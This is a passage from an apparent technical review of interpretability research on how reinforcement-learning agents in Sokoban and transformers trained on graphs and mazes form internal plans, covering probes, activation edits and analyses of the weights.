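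The agent may also loop because it sets off before its plan has settled, then turns back when the plan changes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues saw this in a level they built with one box and two equally good routes, where the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. A forced pause would prevent these false starts too, because the plan would settle before the agent moved. So we can't tell from the disappearance of the loops whether training had favoured the delay or the agent had just changed course.

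To separate these explanations, they retrained the DRC with an extra action, a no-op, that leaves the agent where it is. The penalty for a move was 0.1 points, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the version. They trained each version for 800 million steps, using three random seeds. If the loops were only false starts, the agent would have no particular reason to stand still. But if training had reinforced the delay itself, the agent should delay in whichever way carried the smallest penalty.

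The agents replaced many of their loops with no-ops, and used more no-ops when the penalty for them was smaller. The total number of steps spent in cycles, counting no-ops, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. This is good evidence that most of the loops served to delay the agent's next push, and that they persisted through training despite the penalty because the delay led to more reward later. Some loops remained even with the smallest no-op penalty, and these may have been accidental.

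Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the agents' performance as similar, but the share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, a bigger change than the benefit of extra thinking time. It is slightly surprising that reducing the penalty for no-ops didn't lead to longer pauses. Perhaps discounting was the stronger deterrent, since it penalised every step of delay equally, regardless of the no-op penalty.

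Pacing also does not require a separate mechanism for recognizing that a plan is unfinished. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. An incomplete plan might produce only weak signals for pushing a box, so the agent would wander until those signals grew stronger. Training could reinforce that tendency without the network representing that it needs more time.

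### Long solutions and large searches

Thinking time doesn't extend the agent's planning horizon indefinitely. To test the DRC on boards larger than those it had trained on, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced its output layers, which need a board of fixed size, with probes that read the next action from its recurrent layers. They then built zig-zag levels in which the agent had to push boxes through a series of lanes. The agent solved every level up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards, however much thinking time they gave it. On most collections of human-made levels, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat and additional steps made no further difference, although the agent needed 128 steps to solve one level.

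Lack of time therefore can't be the only limit. Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend its routes by 1.4, which helped longer routes persist. Without this change, the far end of a long route may fade before the rest is complete, and more ticks would then only maintain the same incomplete plan.

The test also can't establish whether the DRC searches among several plans. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed with the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* explores one board position at a time, starting with those that seem to lie on the shortest solution. The length of the best solution and the number of positions A* explores before finding it are two measures of difficulty.

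Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, but the number of thinking steps was only weakly related to the number of positions A* expanded. If the DRC tried alternatives one after another, as A* does, levels with many plausible wrong turns should probably take it much longer.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that A* and the DRC rely on different heuristics. Their A* estimated the remaining work by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes, so it may have searched many positions that the DRC never considers. The DRC also updates every square at once, so it could explore several routes in the time it takes to explore one. Or it might extend a single route for each box and repair that route when it hits an obstacle, without comparing complete alternatives. In all of these cases, longer solutions would take more time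 and the number of alternatives would have little effect, so measuring the benefit of a pause can't distinguish between these explanations.

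## Decoding and altering the plan inside a recurrent agent

The DRC performs better when given a pause, but we can't tell from success rates what the network computes during it. To find out, researchers first decoded and edited the network's activations, and later traced the weights that produce them.

### Two arrows for every square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. Before probing it, they had to guess what form a plan would take. Because Sokoban's rules are local and the DRC has memory for every square, they expected the plan to be laid out across the board, like arrows on a map.

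For each square, their probes read the direction in which the agent will next move onto it (the agent approach direction) and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it (the box push direction). To push a box off a square to the right, the agent moves right onto that square, so a planned push appears as the same arrow on both maps. Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives, but one-square probes did somewhat worse on those.

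The labels record what the agent later did. A high score means the activations predict the agent's behaviour, so a decoded plan can score perfectly even if it leads to an unsolvable board.

Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer's cell state, using 3,000 episodes, and tested it on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The macro F1 scores were:

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
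|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3×3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3×3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Probes score much higher on the activations than on the raw board. Letting a probe see the neighbouring squares roughly doubles its score on the raw board, where a nearby wall or target is a useful hint, but adds at most 0.08 on the activations. The network has evidently already gathered the relevant information from the surrounding squares and stored the result at the square being probed.

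*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the same experiments, describes this layout as an implicit model of the environment. The agent's hidden state can hold a possible sequence of moves and their effect on the boxes, though the agent doesn't simulate the whole game. The summary attributes much of this to the ConvLSTM, whose memory already has the shape of the board. If that's right, the DRC had an advantage that a network without a spatial memory would lack.

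When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The mistakes were mostly in the agent's own path, especially in the stretches where it walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the box routes first and the walking afterwards.

### How the plan changes before the agent moves

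To watch a plan develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. They compared each decoded plan with what the agent eventually did. Scores for both kinds of arrow rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* argues from this result that the agent isn't merely looking up a remembered solution, since a lookup wouldn't necessarily become more accurate with time. The result is some evidence against a lookup, but any process that settles gradually would produce a similar curve, including a lookup that has to wait for information to cross the board. The way the plans change is more revealing.

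In one level, the decoded plan at first took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This was impossible because the box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to reach its other side. Over the next few ticks, a longer, feasible route replaced it. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One box could go only to that target, but the other had an alternative, and by the fifth tick the plan sent it there.

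Bush and colleagues also saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. The routes still formed on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards with the agent removed, although on some of those the finished plan later vanished for no obvious reason.

They then changed the walls in the middle of an episode. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent formed another in all five examples they show. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the agent switched to it in three examples and kept its old route in two. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished. Such an agent would be better at repairing a broken plan than at finding improvements to one that works.

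These examples come from handmade levels and were chosen to make the plans easy to see. Bush and colleagues give no figures for how often each pattern occurs, so the examples show what the network can do but are weaker evidence of what it usually does.

### Sending the agent the long way round

For the main causal test, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long way of doing the same thing. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can reach the area with the boxes by either of two paths. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by either of two routes. They drew 25 levels of each type and reflected and rotated them to make 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option.

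They edited the cell state in two ways. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to every square of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had made that move. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes.

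| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results are most convincing for the last layer, where the trained vectors redirected the box in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%. A general disturbance therefore can't explain much of the effect. The random edits to the agent's path worked surprisingly often, at 27.8% on average, but the success rate varied widely among the five random probes (a standard deviation of 37.9 points). Some random directions happen to push the agent off the short path, leaving only the long one.

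The edit marked a direction on only the first square of the long route. The network filled in the rest, and four steps later the plan that Bush and colleagues decoded followed the whole detour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the arrows only record decisions made elsewhere.

The edits worked less well without the "never" marks, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. The network may therefore plan the agent's path partly by ruling out squares, and box routes more by extending arrows.

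Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better. They went back to the 200 levels in which it blocks a corridor unless it is first given thinking steps. Adding a single arrow could have the same effect as those steps. One version of the edit marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would walk through, and another marked the box as one it would push aside.

In layer 2, the first edit was highly successful and the second did no better than random vectors, but in layer 3 the second was much more successful than the first. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects the conflict between the two plans in layer 2 or just after it, and revises the box's route in layer 3. Their account of what each layer does is a guess, but the experiment supports the more important point that an edit to the decoded plan can replace the computation that would normally have produced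 it.

### Probes on harder levels

This sort of test is more likely to succeed on handmade levels with two clear options. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used the hard Boxoban levels instead, with a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 2 billion steps. They gave their probes the activations from all three layers together, 192 per square, and excluded the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. They tested the effect of their edits on 24,000 cases.

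| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The causal effect is the share of cases in which the edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. For box directions, the best case uses the looser rule that accepts any of the alternative directions.

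The box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves up to 50 steps before they happened. Half of the training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer, so for many levels 50 steps covers the entire solution. A network that prepared only its next few moves would not produce activations that predict moves this far ahead.

The agent-direction result seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who could redirect the agent's path in more than 90% of levels, but the difference probably comes from the tests. Bush and colleagues used Agent-Shortcut levels, where the agent is walking freely, and their edits closed off the short path at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares at arbitrary moments, often when the agent was about to push a box. They later found that the channels for the agent's own movement affect its next action only when it isn't pushing anything, which would explain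 the weak effect without implying that the agent's path is irrelevant.

The probe for the next box was more accurate than the agent-direction probe, yet editing the network's activations along it had almost no effect. The network seems to contain information about which box comes next without using that particular direction to decide, so an accurate probe may not identify a direction that the network uses.

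The effects of the edits also didn't last. On an almost empty board, Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box along an awkward route for four steps and then stopped intervening. The agent computed a shorter route from the box's new position and followed it. It was therefore still planning as it moved, not just carrying out the moves written into its hidden state.

### Larger puzzles

If the plan consists of local arrows, the same weights should be able to produce it on a larger board. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on human-made levels by replacing the output layers with the probes they had used on the zig-zag levels, which read the next action at each square of the last layer. To choose one action, they combined each action's average score, its highest score and the share of squares where its score was positive.

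The substitute agreed with the original output layers on 77.9% of moves on medium levels. Even with this handicap, and with no further training, the network solved some human-made puzzles well beyond anything it had trained on:

| Size of human-made level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 221 of 486 |
| Larger than 10 squares in one dimension | 38 of 203 |
| Larger than 10 squares in both | 64 of 484 |

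The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level. Success fell from 45% on boards of familiar size to 13% on the largest group, but size is only one possible reason. The collections in which it solved no levels were ones the researchers also found challenging, and a substitute that picks a different move one time in five can easily ruin a good plan. The result is stronger evidence that the planning computation works at other sizes than of how well it works there.

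### How the weights draw a route

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the network's 96 hidden channels one by one, without probes. They found that many channels encode the arrows directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will go right. They call these path channels and count 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Most of the rest mark the positions of objects, pick out the next action or have no clear meaning.

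To check the classification, they erased the chosen channels' memory at each step, leaving only what the network had just recomputed. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random. The path channels therefore seem to hold most, though not quite all, of the information that the network needs to carry from one step to the next.

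The network builds a route in stages. The weights that read the board first place a few marks beside the boxes and targets. Small blocks of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then copy marks to adjacent squares, some forward in the direction of the push and others backward. Weaker versions copy a mark from one direction's channel into another's, which lets a route turn a corner. The weights for going straight are larger, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight.

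Obstacles and targets contribute negative values that stop routes from running past them. The same kernels also copy negative values, so a dead end gradually erases the route that led to it. Competing directions on the same square suppress one another, and the strongest survives.

A small example shows how these parts work together. Suppose that a box is on square A and its target is F, with open floor above, below and to the left so that the agent can get behind the box:

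| A (box) | B | wall |
|---|---|---|
| C | wall | wall |
| D | E | F (target) |

The box can go down to D and then right to F. Going right from A leads to a dead end at B. Give each square one value for "push right" and another for "push down", and let each update add the values from the two neighbours along that direction:

v_new(s) = v(s) + v(behind s) + v(ahead of s) − 2w(s),

where w(s) is 1 if there is a wall directly ahead of s and 0 otherwise. Values on the target and on squares without a letter stay at zero, which stands in for the network's stopping signals. At the start, the box puts a 1 in both directions on A, and the target puts a 1 for "push right" on E.

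| Possible push | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right from B | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Down from A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Down from C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Down from D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right from D | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right from E | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After one update, the mark on A has spread forward to C and the mark on E has spread backward to D. The two halves already meet, forming a path that goes down from A, down from C, right from D and right from E. Working forward from the box alone would have taken three updates.

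Meanwhile, the wall beyond B has produced a −1 at B. On the second update, this value spreads back to A and cancels the mark for pushing right. The plan is now settled before the box has moved: "down" beats "right" on A by 2 to 0, and "right" beats "down" on D by 2 to 1 because of support from the target.

The numbers and the rule are invented. The real network spreads each direction over several channels, squashes its values so that they don't grow without limit, and often stores a mark a square or two away from the place it refers to. But the forward copying, backward copying and cancellation all correspond to weights that Taufeeque and colleagues found.

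The example also leaves out time. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, and a single map of arrows can't represent both moves. The DRC handles this with short-term channels for moves up to about 10 steps away and long-term channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away. Directions compete only in the short-term channels. Once the first box has crossed the square, its arrow disappears and stops suppressing the later arrow, which then moves into the short-term channel.

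To turn the routes into behaviour, the network copies the box routes into the agent's channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand. Four more channels pick out the move at the agent's current position, and another four spread that move over the whole board, where the output layers can use it. Editing these last channels changed the agent's next action in 99.7% of cases. However, these edits alter only the final instruction, so the edits to the box channels are more informative about planning.

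### Testing the pruning

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether negative values cause the network to drop a route, using a 20×20 level where the route growing backward from the target takes a wrong turn. The route runs straight past the correct junction, turns at a wall and ends at another wall. Negative values then spread back along this wrong branch, the junction's other branch becomes active and the route connects to the box. When they forced the values at the final wall to be positive, the wrong branch never faded, and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

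They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had lost more than half its strength in one step and was next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term channels. The lower figure isn't surprising, because competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels.

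This is probably the best evidence that the DRC evaluates its plans. The negative value encodes a prediction that a push in this direction will fail, and this prediction causes the network to abandon the moves leading to that push. Together with the steering experiments, this evidence satisfies the conditions for internal planning that Bush and colleagues set out. The evaluation is rudimentary, though, because a blocked square is much easier to predict than a position that has become unsolvable three boxes later.

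### Whether it is search

Search requires several candidate plans and a choice among them. Bush and colleagues believe that the DRC does something close to this, and they describe its method as parallel bidirectional search. They point out that the network extends routes from both ends and drops infeasible ones. Sokoban suits this method unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

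In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues leaned, with low confidence, against the view that the agent compares complete plans by their values. They had seen plans change, but had not seen two complete plans at once with a value for each. They looked for such values by training probes to predict the output of the value head. A probe given the whole board explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer. Probes given one square explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and the researchers found no pattern of different routes having different values.

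Averaging the activations over the board preserved nearly all of the whole-board probe's accuracy. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent still had to cross, a number that almost determines the remaining reward when every step has the same penalty. If so, the value summarises a plan the network has already formed and plays no part in choosing it. Failing to find a value signal is weak evidence that none exists, but the explanation is plausible.

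Later work on the weights narrows the dispute. When a board has two equally good routes for one box, both are visible in the activations at the first tick. Both grow stronger until, within a couple of steps, the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. So the network holds rival candidates at the same time, at least for a single box, and has a mechanism for choosing between them. The 2024 definition of search allowed the candidates to be partial plans, so the absence of complete ones isn't a decisive objection.

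It remains doubtful whether the network chooses a route because it is better. Taufeeque and colleagues loaded two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. In normal play, where all routes start from nothing, that is usually the shortest one.

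It therefore seems fair to call this search in a limited sense. For each box, the network generates partial routes in parallel, eliminates those that hit obstacles and keeps the strongest. It does not count the moves in each finished route, as a classical search program would, but search does not require this. A program that explores outward one step at a time and stops at the first solution is also searching, and it finds the shortest route without comparing lengths.

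There is much less evidence that the DRC searches over solutions to the whole level. Such a search would have to consider different orders for moving the boxes and how the board would look after several pushes. The account of the weights includes nothing that represents a complete future board, and Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

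A failure they reported in 2024 suggests the same thing. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target and never resolves the conflict. Bush and colleagues' examples show the network resolving this kind of conflict, so it has some way of coordinating its boxes, but apparently not a reliable one. A systematic search over whole solutions would not get stuck there.

### Other versions of the network

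Most of these findings come from two trained copies of one design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of the DRC(3,3) from different random starting points and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and clear competition between directions in most. The mechanism therefore recurs across training runs, although all five networks share an architecture.

Bush and colleagues also trained two variants of the DRC for 100 million steps each, one with one layer and nine ticks and the other with nine layers and one tick. The one-layer network solved 84.9% of new levels, and the nine-layer network solved 94.2%. In each network, probes could decode both kinds of arrow, and edits could redirect the agent. The nine-layer network runs its layers only once per move, as an ordinary recurrent network does. It took more moves to arrive at a plan, but it still planned,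 so planning doesn't require the DRC's repeated ticks.

Recurrence may not be necessary either. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves, and found that the box arrows became easier to decode up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and the agent arrows up to about the sixteenth. Edits at the first block redirected the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet also had a decodable plan, with an F1 score of 84.5%, but it had to compute the plan afresh at every move and so could not improve it over time. In both networks, successive layers seem to do the work that the DRC does by applying the same layers repeatedly.

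### Beyond Sokoban

All of this evidence comes from Sokoban, a grid-based game with local rules in which nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that a ConvLSTM is particularly well suited to planning under these conditions.

They took a first step away from them by training a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Each episode has a new maze, at least one ghost and four power pills, each of which lets the agent eat ghosts for 20 turns. Food is worth 1 point, a pill 2 and a ghost 5. A ghost turning a corner can ruin a good plan, so the agent can't choose a route at the start and follow it to the end.

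Bush and colleagues present their probe results for Mini PacMan as preliminary evidence of planning. But the game is still a fully visible grid with local movement, so it tests whether the finding holds with moving opponents more than whether it holds in a different kind of environment.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning in ForageWorld, an environment further from Sokoban. The agents see only part of a large arena, where they have to find food patches that run out and avoid predators. The researchers concluded from the agents' behaviour and neural activity that the agents acted in a structured, planning-like way without a built-in world model or a special memory module.

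This extends the case for emergent planning beyond puzzles, but planning is harder to demonstrate in foraging tasks. A forager has to remember where it found food, and when it heads back to a remembered patch, its internal activity will predict where it is going whether or not it has considered any other route. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so this kind of memory can't account for the plan, and researchers can check every arrow in the decoded plan against the walls.

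## Finding search inside transformers trained on graphs, mazes and text

The transformers that researchers have examined most closely for planning have to choose each output within a fixed number of layers, whereas the DRC can spread its planning over many moves. On graph problems, transformers with almost the same accuracy use very different methods, only some of which involve planning.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

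In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. The input lists the edges, then the root and a goal leaf (a node without children). The model writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

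The model has to choose a branch at the root, but tracing the path back from the goal requires no choices because every node has only one parent. For example, if the root, node 1, has children 2 and 3, node 2 has children 4 and 5, and node 3 has children 6 and 7, then the path back from goal 6 goes to 3 and then to the root, so the first step must be to 3. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses transformers that write out the path from goal to root and then reverse it. Brinkmann and colleagues' model has to output the correct first step immediately, so it can only trace the path back inside the forward pass.

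The model uses backward chaining, working from the goal up to the root. In the first layer, attention copies the starting node of each edge into the position of its end node, so that a single position holds the whole edge. The same layer copies the goal into the last position, where the model produces its answer. In each of the five later layers, the attention head finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies that edge's starting node into the last position. The model can therefore climb up to five edges. If the root is closer than that, the remaining heads stop climbing.

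Linear probes could read complete edges from the end-node positions after the first layer, with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before it. For causal evidence, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input that should be equivalent if the proposed explanation is correct. If the head in layer 4 writes only the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there, however much they differ elsewhere. The score is

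recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L_model is the trained model's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching, which can show that a head matters without showing what its output represents.

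For longer paths, the model uses positions with no useful content, such as commas, as working memory. It copies other nodes into these "register tokens" and climbs the tree from them while also climbing from the goal. If the last position holds a path from B to the goal and a register token holds a path from A to B, the model can join the two and move up several edges at once. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations after the fourth layer with activations from a different tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer ones.

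The model also has a fallback, which Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead. Its last two heads favour children of the current node that have children of their own. They attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of the node it leaves and lowers the score of the node it leads to. Scores therefore fall for leaves elsewhere in the tree, stay roughly the same for other inner nodes, and rise for the current node's non-leaf children. This fallback doesn't depend on where the goal is, but it is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, since a path that enters the wrong leaf can't continue.

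The model forms a plan on paths of up to five edges. The last position collects the nodes between the goal and the current node, and the model uses them to choose its next step. The model hardly searches, because only one route leads upward from the goal. It also has little to evaluate, since a route built backward from the goal in a tree can't lead to the wrong place. The register tokens bring it closer to search, because the model builds fragments of path before it has the information to select among them, then uses those that connect.

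Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upward. They report that other orders seem to involve similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The limit on depth is probably more general. This transformer had to learn the climbing step separately in each layer, whereas the DRC can repeat one learned operation on every tick.

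### Merging paths

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses graphs whose edges have a direction and never form a loop. A node can have several parents, so working backward no longer removes the choices. The model has to output only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The main model had six layers and took graphs of up to 41 nodes. It became almost perfect on new graphs when trained on examples built to make shortcuts useless.

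They found that the model computes, for every node at once, which other nodes can be reached from it. Write R(v) for the set stored at node v. In each layer, v can copy the set belonging to some node u that is already in its own set:

R_new(v) = R(v) ∪ R(u), with u in R(v).

If each set covers everything up to d edges away and u is d edges from v, the merged set extends 2d edges along that route. The reach can double with every layer, so k merges can cover 2ᵏ edges.

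Take a path of eight edges, from v0 to v8. Once the model has read in the edges, each node's set contains only the next node. In the first merge v0 copies from v1, in the second from v2, and in the third from v4:

| | Set at v0 | Set at v1 | Set at v2 | Set at v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges read in | v1 | v2 | v3 | v5 |
| After one merge | v1 to v2 | v2 to v3 | v3 to v4 | v5 to v6 |
| After two merges | v1 to v4 | v2 to v5 | v3 to v6 | v5 to v8 |
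| After three merges | v1 to v8 | v2 to v8 | v3 to v8 | v5 to v8 |

Three merges are enough, since 2³ = 8. The set at v1 now contains the goal, so v1 is a correct next step. Backward chaining would need eight layers to cover the same path, one for each edge. For a path of 100 edges, the difference would be seven merges against 100 layers. The doubling works only because every node merges in parallel. The third merge at v0 depends on two earlier merges at v4, which happened before anything connected v4 to the start. (The algorithm can also run in the other direction, with each node storing the nodes that lead to it.)

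Saparov and colleagues worked backward from the model's answer on one input at a time to recover the algorithm. They set each attention weight in the last layer to zero, or to a large value, and marked it as important if this substantially reduced the score of the model's answer. They then looked for the weights in earlier layers that affected the important ones. They changed individual node names and positions in the input to find out what information each important weight depended on. This gave them a graph of the computation. They counted an input as explained only if every node on the correct path was connected to the final answer by an unbroken chain of merges.

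They did this for 2,000 inputs. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained models, but the method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network. This control matters because a method that searches for chains of merges might find some in any network with enough attention weights. The model may also use other algorithms. A more direct test would be to add a false node to one of the stored sets and see whether the model takes the corresponding wrong turn.

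The doubling is an upper limit that the model often doesn't reach, because many merges did not combine the largest sets available at that layer. A six-layer model has little need to be more efficient. If one layer reads the edges and five merge, it could cover 32 edges, while its input had room for problems requiring at most 20 steps of lookahead. The inefficiency may also explain why a model trained on problems of up to 12 steps could solve those of 13 and 14, but failed to generalise to longer ones.

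Whether this counts as search depends on how much of a plan each candidate has to contain. The model follows all the branches from the start and picks one that leads to the goal, which is search in the usual computer-science sense. However, the set of reachable nodes at v0 isn't a route. It records that v8 is reachable but not the order of the nodes in between, and it may include many nodes on other branches. The candidates are first steps, each of which the model evaluates by whether the goal can be reached from it. So there is good evidence that the model searches over next moves, but not that it selects a complete plan and then follows it.

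Training becomes unreliable on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models with 14 random seeds for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did not learn it more reliably. When the model could write out a depth-first search one node at a time, three layers were enough for all the sizes they tested, but it still had more difficulty with larger graphs. They conclude that future transformers won't learn to search through standard training. That seems too strong given that they tested small networks learning a single task from scratch, though the results show that a network with enough layers for an algorithm may still fail to learn it.

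### Shortest paths without step-by-step search

A transformer can also find the right path using a learned measure of distance. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs of three to ten nodes, with loops allowed. The model reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs outside the training set.

Some of these paths have as many as nine edges, which is far too many for backward chaining in two layers. If the first layer has to read in the edges, only one is left for merging. The order of learning is also evidence against a step-by-step method. The model first learned single-edge paths, then improved on all longer paths together. A model gradually learning to chain steps would probably have mastered the shorter of these first.

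Cohen and colleagues propose that the first layer gives each edge a position in an abstract space, where edges that are close in the graph are close together. They compared the model's positions with ones from spectral graph theory. To calculate these, first build the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original and joins two of them if the original edges share an endpoint. Then form its normalised Laplacian, a matrix with

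- 1 on the diagonal,
- −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where edges i and j share an endpoint, with dᵢ the number of edges that i touches,
- 0 everywhere else.

Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to every edge. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so their numbers can serve as coordinates.

For example, suppose that four nodes form a line, B–S–A–T, and the model has to get from S to T. The edges BS, SA and AT also form a line in the line graph, and the matrix is

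| | BS | SA | AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| SA | −0.71 | 1 | −0.71 |
| AT | 0 | −0.71 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. The eigenvector for 1 gives BS, SA and AT the coordinates 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Only AT touches the target. From S, the available edges are BS, which is 1.41 from AT, and SA, which is 0.71 from AT. SA is nearer, so the next node is A. Cohen and colleagues call this greedy procedure Spectral Line Navigation. At every node, it takes the available edge closest to an edge touching the target.

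In the model's second layer, they found attention heads that pick out the edges touching the current node and others that pick out the edges touching the target. Distances between the model's edge representations also correlated well with the spectral distances (0.92 in the model with four attention heads). A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so their account predicts that a model whose internal vectors have fewer than 45 numbers will not have enough room for the coordinates. A model with 32 failed to learn the task, while one with 64 succeeded. The 32-number model did learn when the graphs had at most 25 edges.

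Run on its own, the spectral procedure found 99.32% of the shortest paths. This is limited evidence that the model uses the same procedure, because any two methods that are right 99% of the time will almost always agree. It would help to know whether the model and the procedure fail on the same graphs. Cohen and colleagues also used more coordinates for some graphs than for others, apparently as many as each graph needed, which makes the procedure look more reliable than a version with a fixed number would be. They did not test whether moving an edge's representation changed the model's route. There is good evidence that the model learned a distance, but weaker evidence that it runs this exact algorithm.

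If this account is right, the model neither plans nor searches. It can choose the right move at each step without having considered the next one. This could count as look-ahead in a very weak sense, because the model uses the edges by which the path might end, but on this account it doesn't represent the moves in between. Testing accuracy alone could not have distinguished this model from one that plans.

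### The map inside a maze solver

Researchers have found representations of the maze inside maze-solving transformers, but have less evidence about how the networks use them to choose a path. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave their models each maze as a list of connected squares in random order, followed by the start and the target. They then trained linear probes on the activations at only the token that marks where the path begins. In their best model, the probes reconstructed nearly all the walls of the maze, most accurately after the second layer. In a smaller model, they also found an attention head that attends to squares one legal step from the current square.

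Their best model often went through walls on mazes of 7×7 squares, which were larger than the dense mazes in its training data. On these mazes, 98.4% of its paths ended at the target but only 29.7% stayed within the corridors, compared with 84.0% on 6×6 mazes. The model had apparently learned to head for the target, and it continued to do so when it could no longer find a legal route.

This evidence was only correlational, and the researchers' early attempts to change the map had failed. A follow-up paper, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), used sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

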